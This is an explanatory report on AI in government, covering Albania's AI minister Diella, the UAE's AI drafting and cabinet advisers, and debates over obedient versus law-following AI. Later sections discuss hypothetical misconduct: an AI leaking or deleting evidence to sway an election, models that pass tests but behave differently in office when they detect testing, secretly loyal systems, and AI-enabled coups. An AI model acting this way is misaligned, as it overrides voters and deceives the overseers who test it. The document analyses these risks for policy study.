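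ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in mid-September 2026. Press reports to that point don't record a conviction, and house arrest before trial is not a finding of guilt. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. This is a critic's accusation that no court has endorsed. The known evidence also doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella, which had no tenders to handle.

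### The actor's lawsuit

Anila Bisha, an actor for nearly 40 years, learned that she was the face of the new minister while watching the cabinet presentation on television with her family. She told Shehu that she had signed a contract in December 2024 that let the state use her face and voice for one year, and only for the e-Albania assistant. People now call her "Minister Diella" in the street, and she has worried about what Diella might say in parliament.

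In February 2026 the actor whose image is used for Diella sued the cabinet, Rama, AKSHI and a company involved in making the avatar. She wants €1 million in damages and asked the court to stop the use of her image until it rules. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) quotes a government spokeswoman who called the lawsuit "meaningless" but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in early March that Tirana's administrative court had refused to suspend Diella but let the main case go ahead. No ruling has been reported on whether the government broke the contract or data protection law.

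Shehu's legal expert, Elton Peppo, sees the case as a matter of personal data, which under Albanian law includes a person's face and voice. But Bisha's complaint also touches on politics. Appearing as a chatbot that explains how to renew a passport doesn't commit her to any political position, but a minister defends the government. Rama could use Bisha's trusted face to promote his policy without persuading her to support it, which he could not have done with a human minister.

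### A machine with no cousins

Rama argued for an AI minister in remarks to the New York Times in January 2026, which Ta Nea relayed. He called Albania a country of cousins, where completely fair dealing is hard, and said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals.

The problem he describes is real. Albania has about 2.3 million people, and an official comparing bids may well be related to a bidder, owe a job to one or be afraid of one. According to figures Brojka cites, 30 former senior officials have been prosecuted in corruption cases and 10 convicted. Transparency International ranks the country 91st of 182 on perceived corruption. Conflict-of-interest rules help only if someone knows about the connection and is willing to report it. An AI system that compares bids has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. It can also apply the same criteria to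 every bid and keep a record of each step. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed thought AI could limit outside influence on evaluations and make them more objective.

People with relatives to favour still write the criteria, choose the training data, set the model's instructions and decide when to override it. Anyone who wants to buy a contract can approach one of them. Outside suppliers also have influence. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) relays local reports that tie the project closely to the Tony Blair Institute, a consultancy founded by the former British prime minister, which has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work. The newspaper also quotes a Facebook user's convincing prediction that the stealing would continue, "but now the blame will go to Diella".

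Moving corruption can still help, because it may become rarer or easier to catch. Today a dishonest firm has to find an official willing to help it with each tender. With a single system, an engineer who slightly increased the weight of "previous experience" could tilt every tender in the country towards established firms, and each individual result would look reasonable. But one system is also easier to inspect than hundreds of officials. Auditors could swap the names on two bids, run them again and see whether the winner changed, which nobody can do with a human panel. Whether Rama's plan would reduce corruption therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders could run such tests, which his government hasn't explained.

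A model can reproduce corruption even after the bribes have stopped. If firms won past tenders through hidden payments, a model trained on those results may learn to rate those firms as good suppliers. Brojka warns that it would then keep choosing them and make the choice look fair. Prosecutors would have nobody to charge because nobody would have committed a new crime.

Human officials can also disobey, an advantage that the argument about cousins leaves out. Corruption cases often depend on a clerk who refused to sign, kept a copy or talked to prosecutors. Tirana Times reports that when Rama presented Diella in Berlin in October 2025, he joked, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father." Loyalty to the prime minister is a risk in a minister for public contracts. Developers could build a system that refuses improper instructions and reports them, but whoever controls it could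 retrain or replace it.

Some of these objections would not apply to a superintelligence. It might notice that the ten-day delivery rule fits only one firm, or trace that firm through three shell companies to the minister's brother-in-law. But it would then be judging the criteria as well as applying them, which would require some idea of what the purchase was for and whose interests counted. The people who set those goals would be targets for bribery. If the system had goals of its own, it might also be open to a kind of bribery, since anyone who could help or hinder those goals would have something to offer. An AI with no cousins could still have interests, so Rama's argument works best for a system too simple to have any.

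Brazil uses AI more modestly, to look for signs of fraud in tenders. Its federal comptroller built the system, called Alice, and officials still award the contracts. A corrupt official has to get past the software, and a corrupt engineer can hide a suspicious contract but can't award one. This design doesn't promise incorruptible decisions, but a thief needs both an official and an engineer as accomplices, instead of just one of them.

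Rama has begun to describe Diella's role more modestly. Addressing the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, he denied that Albania had created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. He said the aim was to make services easier to use, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable.

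This is a respectable position, and close to the one the Constitutional Court took two weeks later. It is hard to reconcile with putting tender decisions "into the hands of Diella", unless Rama meant that the system would recommend a winner and an official would approve it. The official would then have to be free to refuse. But anyone who overrules a system the prime minister has called incorruptible, and chooses a different bidder, will look corrupt. Even an honest official who spots a mistake therefore has reason to keep quiet and sign. Every contract would carry a person's name, as Rama told the UN it should, but that person might not have decided anything.

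## AI that drafts laws and advises cabinets

Governments can also use AI in lawmaking without giving it political office. An AI drafts the bill or briefs the cabinet, and people keep the power to approve the result. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, has an unusually ambitious programme of this kind. Officials in the United States, Sweden and Brazil have used AI in similar ways on a smaller scale.

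### The Emirati programme

In April 2025 the UAE cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" and an office to build it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, a new database would connect all federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures, and public services. AI would use it to track the daily effects of laws, find gaps and contradictions, follow foreign legislation, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, from research to enactment.

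The system was still under development on 20 November 2026, according to the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), and there is no public evidence that it has written a law. Al Hammadi has also said that the UAE changed 90% of its laws in four years, but Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* makes clear that this overhaul prompted the AI project and did not result from it.

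The government has moved faster on using AI as an adviser. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies as an advisory member from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). An official web page now lists it as a member of those boards, but the government has published no record of its advice.

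A second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, followed on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item before the cabinet, according to state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). They draw on an approved set of sources and compare each item with foreign practice and national priorities. They also link it to past cabinet decisions and make a final recommendation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

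At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The stated aims are continuity and speed. It is unclear whether the AI will only prepare the paperwork for decisions that ministers have made or will also help make them. If it helps make them, the decisions could become automated in practice.

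A meeting two weeks later in Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, is documented in more detail. The emirate's Executive Council used an AI platform to analyse proposals, write summaries and comment during the discussion. At the meeting, the chairman approved expanding a nursery programme from 3,253 children to 12,000 places by 2029. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that members can trace every output to its source documents. This helps them check what a summary contains but doesn't help them much in finding omissions.

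### Who approves the output

Emirati officials insist that people will stay in charge. Al Hammadi said at Davos in January 2026 that authority "must always remain firmly human" (WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). Mondaq's *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, a lawyer's reading of the plan, describes a process in which AI writes first drafts and human lawmakers edit them.

Under the UAE's constitution, the cabinet prepares federal bills and the Federal National Council debates them. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the council's 40 members, and an electorate that the rulers select chooses the other half. The president and the rulers can enact a law over the council's objections. Residents and companies can challenge a decision in court, and a court can refer doubts about a law to the Federal Supreme Court. But Emiratis cannot vote out the cabinet that approves the AI's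 work, and the government hasn't announced any right to see which parts of a bill the AI wrote or which options it discarded.

The design would also give the system a role in judging its own laws. The government wrote its plan with Presight, an Emirati AI company, and the consultancy PwC. According to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the plan includes a "digital twin", a live model of the country's laws that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. AI would also collect comments on proposed laws and, once the laws passed, monitor lawsuits and complaints. A minister who wanted to know whether a law had failed would thus rely on the system that drafted it, predicted its success and summarised the complaints. An independent auditor with access to the raw data could reduce this problem.

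Making laws faster creates more checking work. In *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the plan succeeds. Ministers would face them too, because they have to approve each change.

### Cases from three democracies

In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials told staff that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and a presenter suggested that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly said that the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules, only "good enough" ones. It had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules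 cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

Americans have more ways to contest such a rule than Emiratis do. The department must usually publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the important ones. Courts can then strike down a rule that lacks good reasons, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 with the same department's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. But a chatbot can produce plausible reasons for almost any rule, so a well-argued document is no longer good evidence that anyone in the department thought the problem through.

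In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking them what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. His spokesman said he didn't enter sensitive information. The newspaper Aftonbladet ridiculed him, and the AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT".

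In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word request for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The draft included provisions he hadn't requested, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and free water for the household if the city missed it. All 36 councillors approved the ordinance, and Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it only after it became law, because he feared the council would otherwise reject it. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent, then decided that such drafting was probably inevitable.

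### How approval becomes a signature

De facto automation can happen without anyone deciding that the machine should rule. Suppose a pipeline regulator asks an AI for options on safety inspections. The AI offers inspections every five, seven or ten years, with costs and predicted accidents for each, and the head of the agency picks seven. She has made a real choice, but if the best answer was to require automatic shut-off valves, she never had a chance to choose it, because the AI had already narrowed the question to how often to inspect.

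A deadline then shortens the review. The agency's engineers and lawyers had months to argue about a rule when drafting took a year. If drafting takes 20 minutes and the agency has ten times as many rules to issue, reading becomes the bottleneck, and managers look for ways to do less of it. The UAE's new strategy for agentic AI aims to cut the time for government operations and strategy development by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Officials will find it much easier to measure the time they save than the quality of the policy.

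Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people catch a chatbot's mistakes. They gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot that had secretly been set to be right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it overruled it only about a fifth of the time. A time limit made them worse at correcting it, while immediate feedback and payment for right answers made them better. Ministers have more at stake than people doing puzzles in a study, but they rarely get immediate feedback, since a pipeline rule, for example, may take ten years to fail.

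Better advice can lead people to check it less carefully. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge job applicants with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a weaker one, because the weaker one kept them alert. A superintelligent adviser might be right so often that checking seemed pointless, and a minister would then be poorly prepared for the times it was wrong or pursued different goals from the minister's.

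Expertise fades more slowly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Government offices can also lose expertise when experienced people leave and nobody replaces them. ProPublica reported that the US transportation department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

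By this point the head of the pipeline agency has 40 rules on her desk and no engineer to ask about them, so she signs them. American law does little to prevent this. In a 1936 dispute over stockyard fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an official has to consider the evidence personally. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the parties should not have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he reached his decision.

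In many public offices, staff rarely overrule software. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The digital rights group Panoptykon linked this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. An audit by the Eticas Foundation found that Spanish police kept the computer's assessment of the risk of repeated domestic violence in about 95% of cases. These officials may have agreed with the software, but the reasons Panoptykon gave are worrying.

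However, officials may be no more inclined to defer to an AI than to a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, nearly half of them civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than identical advice from a human expert. But officials do defer to human experts, and an AI can advise on all of a department's cases at once.

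Kristersson's habit is safer than the Emirati design in one respect, because a person who asks for a second opinion already has a first one and can notice when the two disagree. The Cabinet AI Advisor gives ministers a finished recommendation on each item, perhaps before they have formed a view. Ministers could write down their own view before opening the recommendation, and staff could occasionally plant a flawed recommendation to see who notices. Airport security tests screeners this way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Both measures would take up some of the time these governments hope to save.

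### Stone and Mittelstadt on who may decide

Even excellent drafts would not settle who has the right to make the decisions. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) use the philosopher Seth Lazar's three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power, and expertise helps a person use it well and for good ends, but none of these gives anyone a right to it. If you would manage a friend's money better than they do, you still have no right to take it over.

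On their account, automation raises a new problem when it creates a new power-holder or changes what an existing one can do. An insurer with a lawful power to set premiums can use software to set them without raising such a problem. Their example of a problematic case is COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who waited for trial in jail, and it let judges rely on scores whose workings were opaque. They argue that a new power relationship like this needs its own justification, even if the court was legitimate before.

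They consider three ways to provide one. Consent rarely works when the stakes are high, because people can't understand the system or can't avoid it. Public reason, which means justifying power on grounds that no reasonable person would reject, suits constitutional basics but not detailed choices, such as how many harmless defendants a court may jail to stop one who is dangerous. They are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who governs and which policies they pursue, and can contest the results. Citizens needn't vote on technical details, since a legislature can set limits and leave experts to work within them. Because equal influence comes in degrees, an imperfect democracy can still give a system some legitimacy.

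The example of the friend is weaker than it looks, because your friend has a right to run his own life but nobody has a right to set pipeline rules alone. Someone therefore has to decide for everyone else, and philosophers who judge power by its results, called instrumentalists, would give the job to whoever does it best. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that even when the results are good, people can still object to being ruled by others they never authorised. That will convince people who already value an equal say, but an instrumentalist can reply that a pipeline explosion is worse than being ruled without authorisation.

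The argument also needs a threshold, because almost any new software changes how officials decide, and a parliament can't authorise every update. A sensible rule would require fresh authorisation when a tool starts to choose between policies or when a private company gains real influence over policy.

Stone and Mittelstadt write about systems that make decisions about people, such as those for bail or university admissions, so applying their argument to drafting stretches it. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect others' interests, and a draft has no effect until someone approves it. If that person reads the draft critically and could refuse it, the people who control the drafting system have influence but not power in this sense. They do have power if approval has become a formality. The legitimacy of AI drafting therefore depends partly on how well humans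 review the drafts.

Kristersson's chats do well on this test. Parliament chose him, he weighed the advice himself, and another election was due within about a year. Porto Alegre's ordinance also does better than its reputation suggests. A chatbot invented part of the policy, but the text was short and concerned water meters, so any councillor could have understood and amended it. Still, Rosário left his colleagues unaware that nobody had worked out what free water would cost the city. If they had known, they might have asked.

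The transportation department is a harder case. Congress gave it the power to make rules, and the public can still comment on proposed rules and challenge them in court. But Congress presumably expected people who understood pipelines to use that power. If staff issue rules they haven't properly examined, the department is using its power in a way nobody authorised. Congress could respond by requiring the department to disclose its use of AI and to name an expert who vouches for each rule.

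The UAE's cabinet had little legitimacy by the standard of democratic authorisation before it used AI, so automation can't take much away. Emirati officials point to results, and accurate AI might well improve them, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that results don't settle who may rule. The programme may also give new power to people who aren't ministers, since whoever chooses the Advisor's approved sources or turns "national priorities" into instructions for it could shape every item that reaches the cabinet.

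*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) studies a separate question, perceived legitimacy, which is whether people recognise power as rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge systems that look objective, but Abiri agrees with them that good performance is not enough. He proposes that institutions the public already recognises should set the rules, explain them in familiar terms and offer a real way to challenge them. The Swedish reaction fits his view, because Dignum's complaint would have applied even if the chatbots had given Kristersson excellent advice.

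### Unelected advisers, old and new

Leaders have always relied on unelected people. Since 1869 a specialist office of lawyers has drafted the British government's bills, and few members of Parliament could write one. American legislators often copy bills from lobby groups. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today and two partners found more than 10,000 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copies of model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. A chatbot's draft might be more neutral than an industry lobby's. It also gives a small-town councillor without staff help that only large governments and rich interests could previously afford.

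This is a good reply to the objection that advice from a machine is illegitimate in itself, but it is weaker on accountability. A lobby group has a known agenda and known opponents. A parliamentary committee can summon a human drafter and ask whose idea a clause was, but a chatbot asked about the same clause may invent a reason.

The larger difference is that many offices now consult the same few models. Suppose ten ministries each have an adviser who overlooks a certain risk 10% of the time. If the advisers are ten people who make mistakes independently, one ministry misses the risk on average, and the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten miss the risk is 10%. No minister would then have a colleague whose different advice could reveal the mistake.

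Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

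Shared models also weaken the checks on a draft. A department may write a rule with a chatbot, receive comments that companies and campaigners wrote with similar chatbots, and then have AI summarise them. Opposition researchers and journalists covering the rule may use the same models. If the models all overlook shut-off valves, the rule can go through full public consultation without anyone mentioning valves. Human advisers have shared blind spots too, as economists did before the 2008 financial crisis, but some economists dissented, and people could find and read their arguments.

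Concentration lets a company correct a mistake for every user at once, but the company, or anyone who gains control of the model, can introduce one just as quickly. The UAE plans a single National AI Gateway through which federal bodies will reach their AI systems. This should make it easier to protect confidential papers and keep records. But whoever runs the gateway could change the advice to many ministries at once, even though every minister would still be free to refuse it.

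## A human leader with an automated government

Voters could still elect a human leader who makes the important decisions, while AI systems replace many of the officials, soldiers and advisers who carry them out. Ministers could still refuse an AI's advice, at least in principle, but this change could remove the possibility of staff refusing a minister's orders. The eligibility rules that kept VIC off the ballot would do little to prevent this, because they cover who may stand for office, not who carries out government work such as processing tax returns.

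Many limits on power depend on those subordinates. A president who tries to jail opponents in violation of the constitution needs prosecutors, police and jailers, any of whom can refuse, delay, resign or call a newspaper. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why American officials sometimes resist. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they obey, and they have moral and political convictions. An AI built only to obey would have none of these reasons to resist. It would also keep secrets, whereas the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government talked.

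### Nixon's list

On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the American presidential election, the White House counsel John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of several hundred staff and donors of George McGovern, Richard Nixon's opponent. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Four days after Dean's request, a White House tape recorded Nixon saying that he would have to throw Shultz out if Shultz objected. Walters locked the list in his safe and in 1973 gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had audited anyone because of it.

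If an obedient AI had been choosing and running the audits, it would have started them that afternoon. It could also have found a respectable reason for each one, since many tax returns contain something questionable, and Congress might never have seen a list.

A law-following AI (one that refuses illegal orders) should have refused Dean's request if he had admitted his purpose. But he could have described the names as a sample of high earners for a test of audit quality. Walters could guess the real purpose from who was asking and when. An AI would have needed the same context, as well as permission to act on a suspicion.

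An AI with its own political judgment might also have refused, but it would then have had to decide whether to tell anyone. Walters kept quiet until after the election, in which Nixon won 49 states. The AI might have sent the list to newspapers in September because it thought voters should know, or deleted it because it preferred Nixon. Either way, it would have been trying to influence an election without anyone's authorization.

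Nixon could have dismissed Walters, but he would have needed a successor willing to run the audits, and the dismissal might have attracted attention. A president who controls an AI system can have someone change its instructions overnight.

Human officials are still an unreliable check on a leader. In 1942 American soldiers and officials carried out Franklin Roosevelt's policy of removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and interning them, although lawyers in the Justice Department had objected. This safeguard often fails, but replacing officials with an obedient AI would remove the protection it sometimes provides.

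### The unitary artificial executive

Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could give American presidents more control over their officials than any president has ever had. He starts from the legal theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view.

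No president can supervise nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. According to Rozenshtein, even a president who loves detail has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Career officials decide the rest. They may not know what the president wants, and they can stall on orders they dislike.

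Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle with tools that already exist or will within a few years. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. An environmental official drafting a rule on wetlands permits would have to submit the draft to the model, which would compare it with the president's energy policy and approve it or send it back. To keep the model from drifting away from the president's views, staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model.

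He also describes how AI could let presidents do more with this control. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor violations. A system that found every expired visa and issued an order for each would make the law far more severe without any change to its text. AI could also generate government messages tailored to each citizen, help justify emergency powers that never lapse, and complete secret military operations before Congress heard of them.

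His proposed safeguards include requiring Congress to authorise powerful government AI, limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days, and creating an independent inspector general for AI. He acknowledges that a president can veto the laws, interpret them narrowly or classify the systems, and that human reviewers may just approve the decisions they are supposed to check. He would therefore also like judges to reconsider the unitary executive theory, because he suspects that delay and dissent among officials help to prevent tyranny.

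In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, presses Rozenshtein on whether such a model could work. His example is an American attack on an alleged drug boat in September 2025. Donald Trump said afterwards that he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guesses that Trump would "absolutely" have taken it, provided it caused him no trouble. If a president's own statement doesn't settle what he would have wanted, a model trained on his statements will sometimes get it wrong.

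Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to predict the president better than officials do now, and that it would matter most on obscure questions that no political appointee is watching. That is a good answer to the objection about accuracy, but Goldsmith also points out that officials discover facts the president didn't know and sometimes change his mind. A model that rejects a draft because it conflicts with last year's speech could keep the president from hearing why the speech was wrong.

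The scheme could also reduce the president's own role. If the model produces a "presidential" opinion on organic food labels, and the president has never thought about them, the model has made the decision under his authority. With thousands of such opinions a week, a system meant to give one person complete control would in effect automate most of the presidency. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a response to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could change presidential records as well as decisions.

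### What American agencies had automated by late 2026

The US government is using more AI, but there is little evidence that it has automated much of the work in which someone might refuse an order. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), the government's inventory a year later listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them in operation or being tested. These figures are a poor measure of how much staff work AI has replaced, because a tool that summarises meetings and a system that screens benefit claims could each count as one use.

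Most of the uses Rozenshtein lists involve sorting or monitoring information. FBI software ranks thousands of calls to its tip line each day by credibility and threat. Federal cybersecurity systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. The Pentagon's Project Maven analyses video, and he says it lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. If so, 1,980 fewer people are in a position to notice something wrong and object. The transportation department's plan to draft rules with a chatbot would also automate staff work, although officials would still have to issue the rules.

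Rozenshtein's closest example of AI monitoring officials is weakly supported. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. Rozenshtein says in his lecture that DOGE used AI to judge from the replies whether each employee's work was essential. But he told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

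In May 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works, perhaps because of technical limits or bureaucratic inertia. Goldsmith doubts that the government is competent enough to build anything like the presidential model within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes that a complete version is unlikely by then, but thinks routine decisions could be automated sooner. An agency could already run every asylum application through a model, and the White House could set the model to reject or accept nearly everyone.

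### Coups with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how an obedient AI workforce could help a leader stay in power illegally. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people's cooperation, and that AI more capable than humans could make most of those people unnecessary. The Soviet hardliners who attempted a coup in August 1991 needed that cooperation, and they failed partly because an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

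Researchers describe three ways that one person or a small group could use AI to take power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use its advantages in strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks to gain power until nobody could stop them.

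An obedient AI in the Soviet unit's place would have attacked. A law-following AI would have refused if it recognised the plotters' orders as unlawful. It might not have, because the plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister and the defence minister, and had declared a state of emergency. An AI with its own political judgment could have decided either way, depending on whether it thought the Soviet Union was worth saving.

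Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to their best models. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers should protect better against secret loyalties than against shared mistakes, because models from different companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person or group. The principles for government use are harder to rely on, because the head of government who would have to enforce them may be the person planning the coup.

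This danger is further off than the one Rozenshtein describes, because no AI in late 2026 could replace an army. But if AI ever can, a leader who has already automated the government would be in a much better position to use it.

### The case for an obedient administration

Officials who resist a leader aren't always protecting the constitution. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Trump's chief economic adviser, Gary Cohn, took a draft letter off the president's desk in 2017 because it would have ended a trade agreement with South Korea. Trump had attacked that agreement during his campaign. Whatever the agreement's merits, an unelected official was preventing an elected president from doing something voters had reason to expect.

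Goldsmith makes the general point to Rozenshtein that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. If AI carried out a new government's policies faithfully, elections would change more of what the state does, and officials could no longer wait for a minister to lose interest. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that letting presidents carry out their policies more effectively would have significant benefits.

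Rozenshtein replies by asking how people would feel if a president they feared had the same power. He also questions whether the president alone speaks for the voters, since they also elect Congress, whose laws officials are supposed to carry out. An official who delays an order because Congress has prohibited the action may serve the voters better than one who obeys.

Part of this disagreement depends on the kind of decision. *Presidential Administration After Arthrex* (Rosenblum and Hills, 2026) argues that an old distinction in American law, between politics and administration, can separate cases where a president may direct officials to achieve policy goals from cases where the law may limit the president to supervising them. On that basis, ending a trade agreement looks like politics, while choosing which taxpayers to audit looks like administration. Obedient AI would be much less dangerous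 if it obeyed the president only on political decisions, but someone would have to build that limit into it.

An AI that always obeys removes a check on the leader, but an AI that may refuse holds political power nobody voted for. Human officials have this power too, but it is spread among many people who have different opinions and risk their jobs by refusing. Suppose an order needs 1,000 officials to carry it out. If 50 refuse, the leader can often find others to do their work, but if 700 refuse, the leader is in serious trouble. If copies of one model do all 1,000 jobs, they will probably all comply or all refuse. The company that trained the model might then have more influence over the result than voters or officials ever had.

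### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One possible solution is to let AI refuse orders for legal reasons but not political ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially in government, should refuse illegal orders and should not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might harm its boss more than it helps.

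They illustrate the danger with a prison. A prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight is rude to a guard. To make an example of him, the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same thing, he can't sue it, because the relevant statute covers only a "person". He can't recover damages from the medical staff either, because they were deceived, and in some states the state itself is immune, so replacing the human warden with an AI leaves him with no compensation.

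Their solution is to impose legal duties on AI directly and bar it from sensitive government work unless its makers can show that it obeys them. Courts could also cancel decisions that came from an AI henchman. In a critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies their central innovation as giving AI legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. In an earlier article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that governments should verify that an agent will obey the law even when instructed not to. A system might pass such a test and still behave differently in office, especially if it could tell that it was being tested.

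The law has some advantages over morality as a limit. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that laws are written down, that democratic legislatures enact them, and that courts can settle disputes about them. An AI that refused to run Nixon's audits on legal grounds would be enforcing limits that people had chosen, which makes its power to refuse easier to justify. The proposal also handles Cohn's case well, because a law-following AI would have left the letter on Trump's desk if he had the legal power to end the trade agreement.

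A law-following AI offers less protection against cruelty that courts allow. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A law-following AI that correctly predicted the Court's decision would have helped carry out the removal, while an AI with its own moral judgment might have refused. People who find that unacceptable have to say whose morality the AI should follow, and what would happen when it disapproved of a law they supported.

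O'Keefe and his co-authors also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether. They don't rule it out, but they worry that citizens would miss out on better services, that rival states would get ahead, and that officials might need trustworthy AI to supervise AI in private companies.

### Who decides what the law means

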